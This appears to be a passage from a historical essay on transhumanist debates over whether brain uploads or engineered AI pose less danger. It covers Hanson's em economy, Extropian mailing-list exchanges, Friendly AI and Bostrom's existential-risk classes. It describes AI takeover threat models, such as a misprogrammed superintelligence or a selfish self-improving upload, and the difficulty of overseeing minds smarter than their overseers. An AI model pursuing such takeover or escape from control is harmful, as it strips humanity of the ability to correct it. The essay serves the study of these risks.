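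The comparison depends on uploads resembling short people in ways they may not. Short people are not organised as a group and think no faster than their neighbours. By Hanson's own account, a large share of a profession might be copies of one person, and some families of copies would be very loyal. Uploads running at 260 times human speed would also find it difficult to befriend humans, since they would wait 43 minutes of their own time for a person to finish a ten-second sentence. And in the version of the scenario that makes humans rich, a large part of the uploads' wages goes to people who have stopped working, a grievance that short people do not have against the tall.

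The stronger part of Hanson's argument is that uploads might leave humans' property alone for fear of losing their own next. Uploads would own property and lend to one another, and if the courts stopped protecting humans, a slow or poor upload might worry that a fast one would take its property too. But uploads could agree to protect only one another. Slave-owning societies have often respected the property of free people while denying slaves the right to own any.

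Hanson adds in a footnote that a similar argument applies to "A.I.s capable of wanting to revolt", so he expected integration to help with designed minds too. He does not claim in the article that uploads would integrate more easily because they had once been human, or that they would be safer than AI.

In Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, challenged the reassurance with a calculation. If each generation of uploads has only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance in one human year is about 40 per cent, which implies roughly a hundred generations a year. Over two years it would be 64 per cent. Caplan made up the 0.5 per cent, and the calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every generation, although institutions that have survived fifty generations may be more secure than new ones. But it shows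 how little time humans would have to notice that something was going wrong. Hanson said he had meant to offer only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two.

### *The Age of Em*

Caplan was responding to Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which works out the scenario in far greater detail. Its uploads, called "ems" (short for emulations), crowd into a few hot, dense cities and work most of the time for wages near subsistence. Hanson said in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that ems would typically run 1,000 times as fast as humans, and that most would be copies of the best few hundred humans. Most would also be "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. Humans would all have to retire, but as a group they would be rich.

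Caplan thought that the selection of workers undermined Hanson's distinction between ems and AI. In another Econlib post, he suggested that employers who copied only a few people would choose the most "robot-like", humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson often predicted what ems would do from what humans typically do, and such people are not typical. Caplan also expected ems to be enslaved, arguing in a later post that most people would feel little sympathy for them and that their creators would control whom to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. Hanson had seen this danger in 1994, when he warned about piracy and about treating uploads as property, but in those passages he relied on uploads' precautions and humans' good sense to avoid it.

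*The Age of Em* still depends on the condition in the 1994 article's title, that uploads arrive before AI. In a 2016 review of the book, Bayesian Investor wrote that its least certain assumptions were those implying that human-level intelligence is hard to understand. These assumptions look weaker now that large language models have improved so rapidly. Hanson had suggested in 1994 that existing hardware might be enough for a slow AI contract lawyer.

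Hanson has not given up the scenario and presented it again in 2026 at a Foresight Institute event, *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026). In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on Overcoming Bias, he argued that no single team is likely to invent a general AI in one enormous leap, so there should still be plenty of jobs for ems whenever they appear. He thought the scenario would remain relevant even if working ems at first earned only 10 per cent of the world's income. But they would be competing with AI for that income, and if an AI can draft Oskar's contracts for $500 a year while Oskar costs $13,000, nobody has a commercial reason to copy him.

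## Whether uploads or Friendly AI should come first

Hanson assumed in his forecast that uploads would work while AI was still out of reach. On the Extropians' mailing list, others argued about whether anyone should try to bring that about. Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI to come first. Den Otter wanted to be among the first uploads, and Eugen Leitl, another regular, thought no human was fit to build a superhuman AI. They compared the dangers of the two technologies much more directly than Moravec or Kurzweil did.

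### Superhuman minds by any route

In the first version of "Staring into the Singularity", written in 1996, Yudkowsky treated the Singularity as an absolute good and assumed that superhuman minds would be nice to people. In August 1999, he told den Otter that he was no longer sure of either. He doubted whether anything was absolutely good, but supposed that if something was, the Singularity was the best way to serve it. He no longer counted human survival, or his own, as a goal.

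He still thought that AI gave people their best chance of surviving, but only because time was short. He put the chance that superhuman minds would be benevolent at 50 per cent, the same as a coin flip, because his estimate was 10 per cent on some days and 70 on others. That March, Yudkowsky had given humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and a superhuman AI in 2020. He expected uploading in 2040 and cited Merkle's plan for mapping a brain, though Merkle had expected the mapping to be affordable by 2009.

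On these dates, both technologies would come too late unless someone sped up their development, and AI needed much less speeding up. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to finish by 2010, or preferably 2005, using a seed AI, his term for an AI built to improve its own design repeatedly. The war he feared did not happen by 2015, so his deadline was wrong, but he could still be right that AI was easier than uploading.

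Yudkowsky was willing to let other people try uploading. As he told den Otter, "my success counts as your failure but your success counts as my success". He objected only to den Otter's wish to hold back AI until uploading was ready.

### Uploading a group at once

In March 1999, den Otter wrote that a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could become superhuman himself. Michael Lorrey called this impractical. He argued that early uploads would be expensive and somebody had to go first, so everyone else would have to decide whom to trust.

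Den Otter's solution was to upload a whole group at once, perhaps 600 or 6,000 people, and then upgrade them at the same rate so that nobody pulled ahead. The technicians would practise first on animals and then on volunteers who did not grasp what an upload could become, such as keen video gamers. Den Otter thought that AIs without consciousness might keep the group in step for a while, but he admitted that each upload would eventually pursue its own interests.

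He also argued that his plan was safer for people outside the group. If the uploads kept the main parts of their personalities, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the selfish ones probably wouldn't risk a lethal fight over it. If they changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than with a superhuman AI. He concluded that everyone's chance of survival was probably better than 10 per cent, and might reach 50 per cent for members of the group.

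This argument explicitly defends the fourth claim, that uploads are safer than engineered AI. Its first half depends on who joins the group. Den Otter was recruiting people who wanted to become superhuman before anybody else, and he wrote that those who stayed out for fear of being cheated would "die like the lemmings they are". Such a group might contain few altruists. The second half assumes that engineers can't make an AI more likely to be kind than a mind that has changed at random. If they can, an upload that has lost its personality is less likely to be kind than an engineered AI.

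Yudkowsky thought the second half described what would probably happen. But he added that the plan's chance of being carried out mattered as much as its result, and that a scheme with so many conditions would leave more time for nuclear war or runaway nanotechnology to come first. He also estimated that, even on extremely optimistic assumptions, den Otter had a 1 per cent chance of being among the first six uploads, whereas an extreme pessimist might give AI a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent.

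Den Otter replied that the group could be much larger than six. In a later exchange Yudkowsky assumed a group of a thousand in which only one member could win, giving each a 0.1 per cent chance, against 30 per cent with AI. When Den Otter asked where the 30 per cent came from, Yudkowsky admitted that he had made it up. These comparisons concern which technology a selfish person should support, not which is safer for everyone else.

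In late 1999 Yudkowsky offered to put the whole group through the uploading machinery, start them all at the same time and walk away. Alternatively, they could upload him too, without upgrades, to act as a judge and make sure the others advanced together. The offer was partly a joke about den Otter's low opinion of altruists, but it exposes a weakness in the plan, because people who upload together out of mutual distrust still need an operator they all trust.

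### Editing a mind from the inside

Billy Brown was not worried about a single upload. He thought the brain was a huge mass of interconnected neural networks that one person could not improve much. He expected that by the time an upload had finished his first crude alteration, many other people would have been uploaded too.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H: Upgrading*, agreed that a brain would be hard to alter, and compared the task to finding the spirit of a painting by examining it pixel by pixel. But he doubted that the company would arrive in time. A brain needs a lot of memory relative to its processing, so a computer with enough memory for an upload would have more speed than the upload needed. He expected the first upload to experience days or even years each second. At one day per second, it would live through about 237 years in a day.

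He also described how he would do it himself. He would study the signals between parts of the brain, which might be simpler than the parts themselves, and retrain his visual cortex to picture neurons instead of light. He would make backups and operate on a duplicate.

Four months later Yudkowsky was much more worried about the effects of such changes. He told den Otter that human minds are messy and "NOT designed to tolerate architectural changes", so an upload was far more likely than an AI to go destructively insane. He wrote that even from a strictly selfish point of view, he would rather trust an AI than an upload or himself. Here he argued from safety and reached the opposite conclusion to the fourth claim.

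Den Otter suggested that an upload could guard against insanity by running copies of himself at very low speed, trying different settings on them, and adopting a change only after a copy had lived with it successfully. This would catch a change that drove a copy mad within an hour, but slower damage would be harder to catch. If the copy ran at a thousandth of the upload's speed, the upload would have to wait a thousand years of his own time to see how the copy behaved after one year. He could speed the copy up, but then it would have more opportunity to outwit him. Den Otter also suggested removing the copies' free will, which would make them less dangerous but also a poor guide to how an intact mind would react.

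An upload might lose conscious experience as well as sanity. In October 2004, on Yudkowsky's SL4 mailing list, Jeff Medina wrote that people would gain nothing of value by engineering conscious experience out of the mind. Another member disagreed, because he thought subjectivity was irrational and came from our poor knowledge of our own workings. An upload who shared that opinion might remove his own experience and consider it an improvement. Testing the change on copies of himself first would not help, because he would judge the test a success.

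Den Otter's strongest point was that flawed humans would have to make the AI, so he saw no reason to trust it more than its programmers. A machine can behave better than the person who built it, but a programmer who is mistaken about what he wants it to do will build that mistake into it. Yudkowsky had written that he understood both human motives and those of Elisson, his planned AI, and that he trusted Elisson. But Elisson was only a design, so Yudkowsky was comparing real people with a machine he assumed would behave as intended.

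### What Friendly AI added

In 1999 Yudkowsky believed that intelligent minds were naturally altruistic and that selfishness was a complicated addition made by evolution. He could not be sure, so he flipped a coin. By March 2000 he was thinking more about what a designer could do.

Yudkowsky (2000) argued in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* that if all sufficiently advanced minds end up with the same goals, nobody can influence the outcome, and it makes no difference whether the first such mind began as a human. If they don't, a designer can give an AI instructions that it will carry out "for lack of anything better to do". He proposed a "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator of a computer network, that would offer everybody the chance to upload and become superhuman, and would prevent them from harming one another. Yudkowsky thought Den Otter would get his wish sooner by supporting this AI than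 by organising a thousand people to upload together.

He also argued that humans and AIs lie on a single continuum of possible minds, so if a group of humans could do a job safely, people could build an AI that would do it safely too. This makes a suitable AI possible in principle, but its builders still have to find that design among all the unsuitable ones, whereas anyone looking for a trustworthy human can choose from people who already exist.

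Den Otter was not persuaded. He argued that neither humans nor evolving AIs could be trusted. If people insisted on building a Sysop, he wanted them to build between three and ten and have them decide by majority vote, as the main computers in an airliner do. Voting protects against faults that affect one machine at a time, but if a single team designed all ten and misunderstood something about human welfare, all ten might vote the same way.

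In the autumn of 2000 Yudkowsky set aside his general work on AI to write about what he called Friendly AI. That October he complained that Marvin Minsky, who had heard him speak on the subject, was still at an early stage of the problem. Minsky's example was an AI that is asked to prove a famous mathematical conjecture and kills everyone so that nobody can interrupt it. Goertzel expected a Friendly AI to grow more intelligent slowly, inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to design for one.

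Yudkowsky announced the first draft of *Creating Friendly AI* in April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), and launched the finished version in June. The draft was twice as long as the rest of his work on building an AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, by an AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The definition also covers whatever the AI later becomes, so the designers can't rely on the AI remaining stupid or believing something false, and should assume that nobody will be able to restrain it by force.

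Yudkowsky wrote that the term "Friendly AI" referred to how an AI behaves and did not imply producing that behaviour by copying the human instinct for friendship. He attributed selfishness, and people's habit of believing whatever suits them, to evolution. An upload would start with these traits, which a Friendly AI need not have. Vinge had doubted evolved minds for similar reasons, but Yudkowsky now had a programme for building a different kind of mind.

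A Friendly AI would still have to get its morality from somewhere. Yudkowsky imagined two political parties fighting over whether cars should drive on the left or the right. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI that copied one party's answer might be wrong, but an AI that understood what both parties wanted could work out the answer for itself. He hoped that a good enough Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was.

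If this works, it avoids the main objection to uploading a few people, which is that their personal faults would affect everyone. But the AI needs a standard for distinguishing what the programmers really value from their mistakes. In the example this is easy, because Yudkowsky stipulated that everyone wants fewer accidents. When people disagree about what matters, as den Otter and Yudkowsky did about survival, an AI can't settle the question by measuring progress toward a shared goal.

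### Leitl's case for slowing down

The two sides argued most fiercely in June 2002, in a thread on the Extropians' list called "fluffy funny or hungry beaver?" Lee Corbin praised efforts to build friendliness into AI, but feared that the first successful group would win because it left out the "touchy-feely stuff" that might save his life. Leitl (2002) replied that he wanted people to stop trying to build such an AI. He did not object to AI as capable as an insect or a small mammal, but he thought a successful experiment with a self-improving mind would very probably destroy life on Earth.

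Leitl gave several reasons the next day. He said a seed AI would grow through "uncharted expanses of complexity", and since its makers were not superhuman, he did not see how they could know where it would end up. He also did not trust anybody "who goes on two legs" to build one.

Leitl also objected to what would happen if Yudkowsky succeeded. An AI that controlled the hardware on which everyone lived could enforce its rules absolutely, and Leitl thought absolute enforcement was evil whatever the rules were. He argued that people reach a rough consensus about ethics and keep revising it, with no party being all-powerful, and that a fixed code would bring stagnation.

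Yudkowsky answered that he had stopped promoting the Sysop, and that Friendly AI did not depend on it. He saw no moral difference between making a murder physically impossible and threatening the murderer with life in prison, except that the first worked better and caused less fear. But he said that altering people's thoughts so that they never wanted to commit murder would be "entirely evil". He also said that a Friendly AI would learn the process by which people improve their morality, rather than adopt a fixed code, and that if Leitl had a good argument against absolute enforcement, the AI would recognise its force.

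The last answer assumes that the AI is already Friendly, but Leitl was asking what would happen if it wasn't. An AI that has learned the wrong process may find a good argument unconvincing. Prisons are different because people can break an unjust law, hide from the police or vote for someone else, and over time this has helped to change many laws. If an AI enforced a mistake perfectly, people could only hope that it would listen.

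Leitl's alternative was to get through what he called a window of vulnerability. People are slow and depend on a fragile natural environment, so a fast-growing AI could kill them before they had time to react. He wanted to restrict the most dangerous experiments and meanwhile move people out of their biological bodies, so that they could think fast enough to confront a runaway AI "in person, and as meaningful players". He mainly wanted to make people harder to kill, whereas den Otter had wanted to reach superhuman power before an AI did.

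Yudkowsky quoted Leitl as saying that those who refused to upload would be "dogfood". Leitl answered, "Godfood, rather," and called it a possible outcome of an informed choice. His argument therefore supports only part of the fourth claim. Uploading first would protect the people who upload, but he accepted that some of the others would probably die.

Leitl explained how slowing down would help by picturing runaway AIs that start at separate points and grow exponentially, like crystals forming in a cooling liquid. People could influence the number of starting points and the strength of the feedback that drives the growth. If N projects each have a small chance p of starting a runaway in any year, the average wait for the first one is about 1/(Np) years. If its power then grows as e^(kt), it increases a thousandfold in about 6.9/k.

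Halving the number of projects, N, doubles the average wait before a runaway starts. With 100 projects that each have a 0.1 per cent chance a year of starting one, closing half of them raises the wait from ten years to twenty. Halving the growth rate, k, doubles the time the runaway takes to grow, but if it needs only a week to become a thousand times more powerful, people gain just one more week. Most of the benefit therefore comes from preventing the start, which requires a ban that works. Yudkowsky complained that Leitl had not connected his variables to anything people could do.

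### A few restrained uploads

Yudkowsky said that Leitl had once described a definite plan to him in an online chat. A small group of uploads would put off making themselves more intelligent until they had scanned a few million people, suspended them and spread them across the solar system. All this had to happen before anyone built a seed AI. In an earlier message, Yudkowsky had put the group at five and claimed that they would upload people by force.

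Leitl told him to take out the force. He called the plan an "ad hoc scenario" and too idiotic to put up for general discussion. Yudkowsky then said Leitl had called it just a "sample scenario" and complained that this left Leitl with nothing to offer. Leitl agreed that he had no specific scenario, so it would be unfair to treat the plan as his considered position.

The plan still deserves a test, because it is meant to provide the benefit of uploading without the danger of superhuman uploads. It depends on five people choosing not to make themselves superhuman, though they could at any moment. Leitl had refused to trust any human with a seed AI, but he would have to trust these five with much the same power. They might at least watch one another, whereas a lone AI would have no peers to watch it.

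Scattering millions of people would protect them from a nuclear war or an accident confined to Earth. It would do less against the disaster Leitl feared most, a hostile superintelligence that suspended people could neither fight nor flee. He expected it to expand into space at close to the speed of light, and light reaches Neptune in about four hours.

### Three replies to uploading first

Yudkowsky's most direct objection was that the technology for uploading millions of people would produce an AI first. He asked whether nobody would have built one from the computing power "just lying around in the basement." In 1999 he had estimated that simulating a brain's neurons in full detail might take a thousand times more computing than the mind needed. On that estimate, a machine able to run one upload could run a thousand equally capable, efficiently designed AIs.

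This assumes that people would know how to write such an AI, as Yudkowsky thought they soon would. Leitl doubted that any team could write an AI explicitly. He expected one to come only from a simulated evolution that repeated part of what life on Earth had done in a billion years, which might take more computing than running millions of uploads. The plan also required much less computing than Yudkowsky implied, because the millions would be suspended and only the few active uploads would have to run. The suspended uploads would still require good scanners to create and memory to store.

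Later events favour Yudkowsky's view of the order, since large language models became powerful while human uploading was still far off. But engineers trained these models instead of writing them explicitly, so Leitl had some reason for his doubt.

Yudkowsky also argued that attempts to slow research stop the wrong people, because a ban restrains universities and charities before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states. He had similarly told den Otter that you can't steer a car by shooting out its tyres. Ames (2002) agreed that a ban was impossible, since millions of computers around the world could run the experiments. He thought that how an AI turned out would depend on how people built it, and said he would not stop trying.

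The argument is strong against a voluntary pause or a ban that anyone can evade. A few days later Rafal Smigrodzki wrote that effective control would take a global government, surveillance of all advanced computers and a willingness to destroy dissenting nations. He did not expect governments to be frightened enough until it was too late. But a ban is easier to enforce if dangerous research needs equipment that inspectors can find, and Leitl believed it did. He replied to Smigrodzki by comparing the necessary controls to those on genetic work with dangerous germs, which requires trained experts, a large budget and special supplies. He wrote that a large computing facility would be impossible to hide, and so would the sudden disappearance of leading researchers.

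Corbin's fear about touchy-feely stuff is a problem for both sides. If care slows a project down, both a ban and an open race hurt careful developers. Yudkowsky wanted his team to do a great deal of extra work on Friendliness and still finish before anyone who skipped it, so he needed either a large lead or a reason to think Friendliness would not take longer.

Yudkowsky's last argument was that only superhuman help could end the danger. He foresaw either a successful Singularity or extinction, with people inventing new ways to destroy themselves until what he called the "transhuman cavalry" arrived. He thought Friendly AI could provide this help soonest, but uploads would also count if they could be developed in time.

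If the risk of extinction stays at 1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century without help. But an AI built in a hurry to provide that help might kill people instead. Suppose an AI built today has a 50 per cent chance of being Friendly. Waiting twenty years carries an 18 per cent risk of extinction, and is worth it if the extra time raises the chance of Friendliness above 61 per cent. Den Otter pointed out in 1999 that there had been no nuclear war in fifty years, and that even a full-scale one would leave survivors, whereas a hostile AI would kill everybody.

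Neither man resolved the other's main question. Yudkowsky had asked how uploading, which needs so much computing power and neuroscience, could happen before somebody built a seed AI. Leitl replied that it would "obviously" happen by promoting the alternatives while preventing a seed AI, which restates the goal. Leitl asked how anyone could choose the starting state of a mind so that it would still be friendly after growing beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky replied that the mind would help to correct its makers' mistakes, provided it could recognize them as mistakes. He did not explain how its makers would find out beforehand whether it could recognize them.

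### Arguments from safety and from feasibility

Some members thought the dispute was premature. Hal Finney saw little evidence that AI was on a successful path, and mentioned the disappointing progress of Cyc, a long project to teach a computer common sense. He knew of no mainstream AI researchers who had endorsed Yudkowsky's plan. He also thought nanotechnology, biotechnology or brain enhancement might create severe dangers long before AI did.

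Smigrodzki noticed that Leitl seemed to agree. Leitl did not expect human-level AI for decades. He expected the hardware in 2040 at the earliest, though he called that date meaningless. Smigrodzki asked how Yudkowsky's project could be both a threat to everybody and too incompetent to get started. Leitl conceded that no current project was dangerous. He was arguing against the idea because it might inspire people with a better chance of succeeding.

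| Participant | Position | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Den Otter | Upload a group first | Safety, above all his own |
| Lorrey | Uploading everyone at once won't work | Feasibility |
| Brown | A lone upload is no great threat | Safety |
| Yudkowsky | Build AI first | Feasibility, and the safety of designed minds |
| Leitl | Restrict AI and move people out of biology | Safety |
| Corbin | Encourage friendliness in AI | Safety, given that someone will build it |
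| Ames | Build AI carefully | Feasibility of a ban, and safety |
| Finney | Other technologies may be urgent sooner | Feasibility |
| Smigrodzki | Would like to upload, but expects AI first | Feasibility |

Smigrodzki wrote that he wanted to upload immediately but was convinced that superhuman AI would come first. Someone with this view might work on Friendly AI without thinking it any safer than an upload, because he believed uploading would arrive too late to help. Arguments about timing therefore need to be separated from arguments about safety.

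### The same people in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI online with More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an account by a declared supporter of advanced AI, reports that Yudkowsky now considers Friendly AI a failed project. Nobody can inspect how large language models reach their results, and he believes a superintelligence built by the same methods would kill everyone.

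Yudkowsky therefore wants something close to the ban he once dismissed as wishful thinking. Under the treaty he proposes, the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. In 2002, Leitl recommended a "liberal application of high explosive" to any seed AI about to run away, and Yudkowsky asked him how he would justify that. The treaty also relies on Leitl's point about detection, since a data centre is much easier to find than a computer in a basement.

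Max More emphasised the danger of doing without AI, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might help. The Mindplex account does not mention uploading. The closest suggestion it reports is that if people can't make powerful AI safe, they might do better to enhance their own brains or merge with AI, so that they develop alongside it. Yudkowsky remained sceptical.

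## Uploads as an existential risk

Members of the Extropians' list mostly argued about which technology to speed up and which to hold back. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) described how either uploading or AI could permanently ruin the future. An upload that takes over the world is first on one of its lists of disasters, followed by a badly programmed AI. In 2004, Bostrom argued that even without a takeover, competition among uploads could produce a rich world with nobody conscious in it.

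### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly they would affect each person. Car theft is personal and endurable, because the owner can recover from it. Genocide is terminal but local, while an existential risk is both terminal and global. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

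The second half of the definition covers disasters that kill nobody. Bostrom thought people could become posthuman, with far greater abilities and much longer lives, and he counted the permanent loss of that chance as a catastrophe. Someone who doesn't want to become posthuman may think some of these disasters are harmless.

He divided existential risks into four classes:

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden accident or attack.
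- In a crunch, human life continues but never becomes posthuman.
- In a shriek, some people or machines become posthuman, but the result is only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value.

Nick Bostrom argued in his 2002 paper "Existential Risks" that it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. Uploads appear in two of his categories of disaster. He called these "shrieks", in which humanity reaches a posthuman future that realizes only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable, and "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilization gradually loses what we value.

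### One upload takes control

Bostrom called the first shriek on his list "take-over by a transcending upload". It has six steps.

1. Uploading works before anybody builds a human-level AI, and it preserves a person's memories, skills, values and consciousness.
2. An upload makes itself more intelligent by running faster, adding hardware or streamlining its own design.
3. Beyond a certain point, each improved version is clever enough to design a better one.
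4. This happens so suddenly that everyone else is still at a roughly human level.
5. The upload uses its advantage to invent new technologies and becomes enormously powerful.
6. It is selfish, and prevents anyone else from uploading.

The future then reflects one person's preferences, and in the worst case Bostrom thought it would be "worse than worthless".

Billy Brown had disputed step 4 on the Extropians' mailing list because he expected many people to upload before the first upload could improve himself much. Bostrom claimed only that one upload could pull ahead if the process was sudden.

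Step 6 is the only one that depends on the upload's character. A generous upload could go through the first five steps and then offer everyone else the same powers, so the outcome depends heavily on who is uploaded first. Bostrom suggested no way of choosing that person. A candidate's past behaviour is a limited guide, because he has never had unchecked power over everyone else.

A kind person's values might also change while he improves himself. In a footnote to a later revision of *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom suggested "safety pacts" to prevent this. An upload would authorize people he trusted, or a copy of himself, to undo a change if they thought he would have rejected it beforehand. The overseers would need a way to enforce their decision against a mind that had become cleverer than they were. A selfish upload's copy would also be selfish, and might see nothing to correct.

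### Selfish uploads and badly programmed machines

The AI disaster in the 2002 paper begins with a mistake much like the one in Minsky's example. A superintelligence is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Its makers have given it the wrong goals, perhaps by setting as its highest aim something that was useful only as a means. Bostrom listed this kind of failure twice because faulty goals might lead either to extinction or to a badly impoverished future.

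| Scenario | What goes wrong | Place in Bostrom's lists |
|---|---|---|
| One upload takes over | The upload is selfish | First among shrieks |
| Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers give it the wrong goals by mistake | Fourth among bangs, second among shrieks |
| Repressive world government | Its rulers, who may control the first superintelligence, impose their own narrow values | Third among shrieks |

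A selfish upload would be a disaster even if the engineers did everything right. Better engineering could prevent a badly programmed superintelligence, but an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could still let them impose their values on everyone. Anyone who builds an AI to avoid the danger of a selfish upload therefore has to worry about selfish owners as well as faulty goals. However, several people can agree on an AI's goals before they switch it on, whereas an upload starts with the person's existing motives. Bostrom did not make the argument about selfish owners or the one about agreeing on goals.

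He wrote that he had ordered the disasters within each class roughly by how probable he thought they were, though he offered his ranking of the bangs mainly as a basis for discussion. His lists don't show that he considered uploads more dangerous than AI, because he also ranked badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs and gave no figures for comparing one class with another.

The ranking also depends on which technology is likely to come first. If uploads have a 60 per cent chance of arriving before AI, and whichever comes first has a 10 per cent chance of causing a shriek, the chance of a shriek is 6 per cent from uploads and 4 per cent from AI, although the two are equally dangerous.

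The names of the classes also don't show which disaster would kill more people. By Bostrom's definition, it would not be a bang if an upload killed everybody else, because one intelligent being from Earth would survive. But he called it a bang when the machine turns the solar system into a calculator, even though that machine is also an intelligent being from Earth.

### How competition could remove consciousness

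In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued that a world of many equally powerful uploads could lose everything we care about, even though none of them could easily take over. He challenged what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will go on producing better things because it has done so until now. Only planets where life succeeded have observers, so our own success is weak evidence that evolution usually turns out well.

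His argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Uploads can copy themselves much faster than the economy can grow.
2. As in Hanson's forecast, incomes will fall close to subsistence unless somebody limits copying, and the most efficient uploads will multiply at the others' expense.
3. The most efficient minds may have no pleasures, or no consciousness at all.
4. Nobody is able to change what the competition rewards.
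5. Therefore the kinds of mind we value may dwindle or disappear.

The first premise is the strongest. Bostrom thought an upload population might double in days. Even if doubling took a week, one upload would have about 4.5 quadrillion copies after a year. Settling space would not solve the problem, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would gain resources more slowly than an exponentially growing population needs them. Average incomes have risen in modern times because people have far fewer children than they could. People evolved to desire sex and love their children, but not to strongly want as many descendants as possible. If they had, far more men would try to donate to sperm banks.

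Bostrom described two ways the third premise might come true, the first of which he called "The Mindless Outsourcers". Oskar, the uploaded lawyer who works for less than his rivals, might stop doing his own arithmetic and rent a specialised module, a piece of some other upload's mind. Later he might rent a language module to express his thoughts and an executive module to make decisions about his personal life. Each change would save money. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they would gradually lose business. Eventually Oskar may be a collection of rented parts in which nobody is having any experiences. If this happened to everyone, Bostrom wrote, the result would be an "uninhabited society", with wealth and clever machinery but nobody to benefit from them.

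Bostrom admitted that modules might have to fit one another so closely that minds of roughly human size remained the most efficient, but he saw no compelling reason to assume this. It is also uncertain whether the rented modules would be unconscious. Bostrom compared such complex systems to corporations, which most people assume have no experiences beyond those of their employees. But if Chalmers was right that consciousness depends only on how a system's parts affect one another, a closely connected set of modules might be conscious, perhaps in a way very different from ours.

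The second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", avoids this dispute because the workers are still conscious. They spend their lives on repetitive drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Friendship, music and games have disappeared because they are unprofitable.

One objection is that apparently useless activities often benefit those who do them. A peacock's tail shows that he is fit enough to grow and carry it, and people may tell jokes or write poetry partly to advertise their abilities. Bostrom replied that many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without mates. Uploads could also hire auditors to inspect their minds and certify their abilities, much as a bank checks a borrower's financial statements rather than his watch. Some of these displays, such as gang violence, are also not worth preserving.

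Bostrom saw no strong reason to believe or deny that evolution would lead to either scenario by default, so his argument is a case for caution rather than a prediction. It also applies to AIs, which he expected to copy themselves just as quickly, so it gives little reason to think uploads are more dangerous.

### Who could control the competition

Bostrom first considered preventing the ruthless kinds of mind from appearing. Uploads could check that every copy was exact, which would stop accidental mutations. But minds also change as they learn, and combining modules might produce unintended traits. Some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he saw no ethical way to remove them from the population.

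Bostrom preferred to change what the competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise minds that still enjoy life. He gave three reasons to doubt that people who value such minds would pay for them without a tax. The more efficient minds might steal from the others or influence the law in their own favour. Over a very long time, some of the people who valued leisure, or their descendants, might stop valuing it. And if a million people all want such minds to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay.

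One country could not solve the problem alone. Suppose it spends enough on leisure to make its economy grow a tenth more slowly than its rival's. By the time the rival's wealth has doubled 33 times, the rival is about ten times richer. Bostrom therefore concluded that only a "singleton", a world with just one independent power at the highest level, could control evolution. That power could be a democratic world government, an alliance, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a self-enforcing moral code.

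Bostrom acknowledged that this remedy is dangerous, because an oppressive singleton may be oppressive everywhere and forever. The selfish upload in his 2002 paper would itself be a singleton, since it would have no rivals. It would end the competition that could lead to a whimper, but it would cause a shriek in doing so. The remedy therefore works only if the singleton has good values, and a singleton is by definition so strong that nobody outside it could correct it.

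If uploads can double their numbers in days, people would also need to agree on limits before many of them had uploaded. Governments rarely agree in advance about a danger that nobody has seen. A Friendly AI might set limits faster, and Bostrom mentioned a friendly superintelligence as one possible singleton in an appendix to the 2002 paper, but he did not argue that people should therefore build one before they upload anyone. In 2004 he left open which policies to support in the meantime.

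### The *Transhumanist FAQ*

Bostrom (1999), in *The FAQ is completed!*, announced a list of common questions about transhumanism, with answers running to more than 15,000 words. He did not want to play down any genuine problems that objections raised. Bostrom (2003) explained uploading and superintelligence to general readers in version 2.1, which the World Transhumanist Association published.

His answer on uploading is mostly encouraging. It mentions long life and backups, as his 1998 draft had, and adds that uploads could live more cheaply than people who need food and houses, think faster, travel as signals at the speed of light and improve their minds more easily. He also reassures readers that an upload could have a simulated body and enjoy food, drink and sex. The only danger to society he mentions there is still the scarcity that unregulated copying could cause.

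In the answer on superintelligence, uploading is one of several ways to create it. Researchers might imitate the brain's methods of learning, use more traditional AI techniques, or upload a person and then enhance the result. Bostrom wrote that the most important question was how to make superintelligence benefit people instead of harming them, but he didn't say whether that depends on which method researchers use.

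The 2003 FAQ lists AI among the gravest risks of the coming decades, together with nanotechnology, biological warfare and nuclear war, but it does not list uploads. This omission is only weak evidence that Bostrom considered uploads safer, because he referred readers to his 2002 paper for other risks, and the selfish upload heads that paper's list of "shrieks". Someone who read only the FAQ would not find that scenario.

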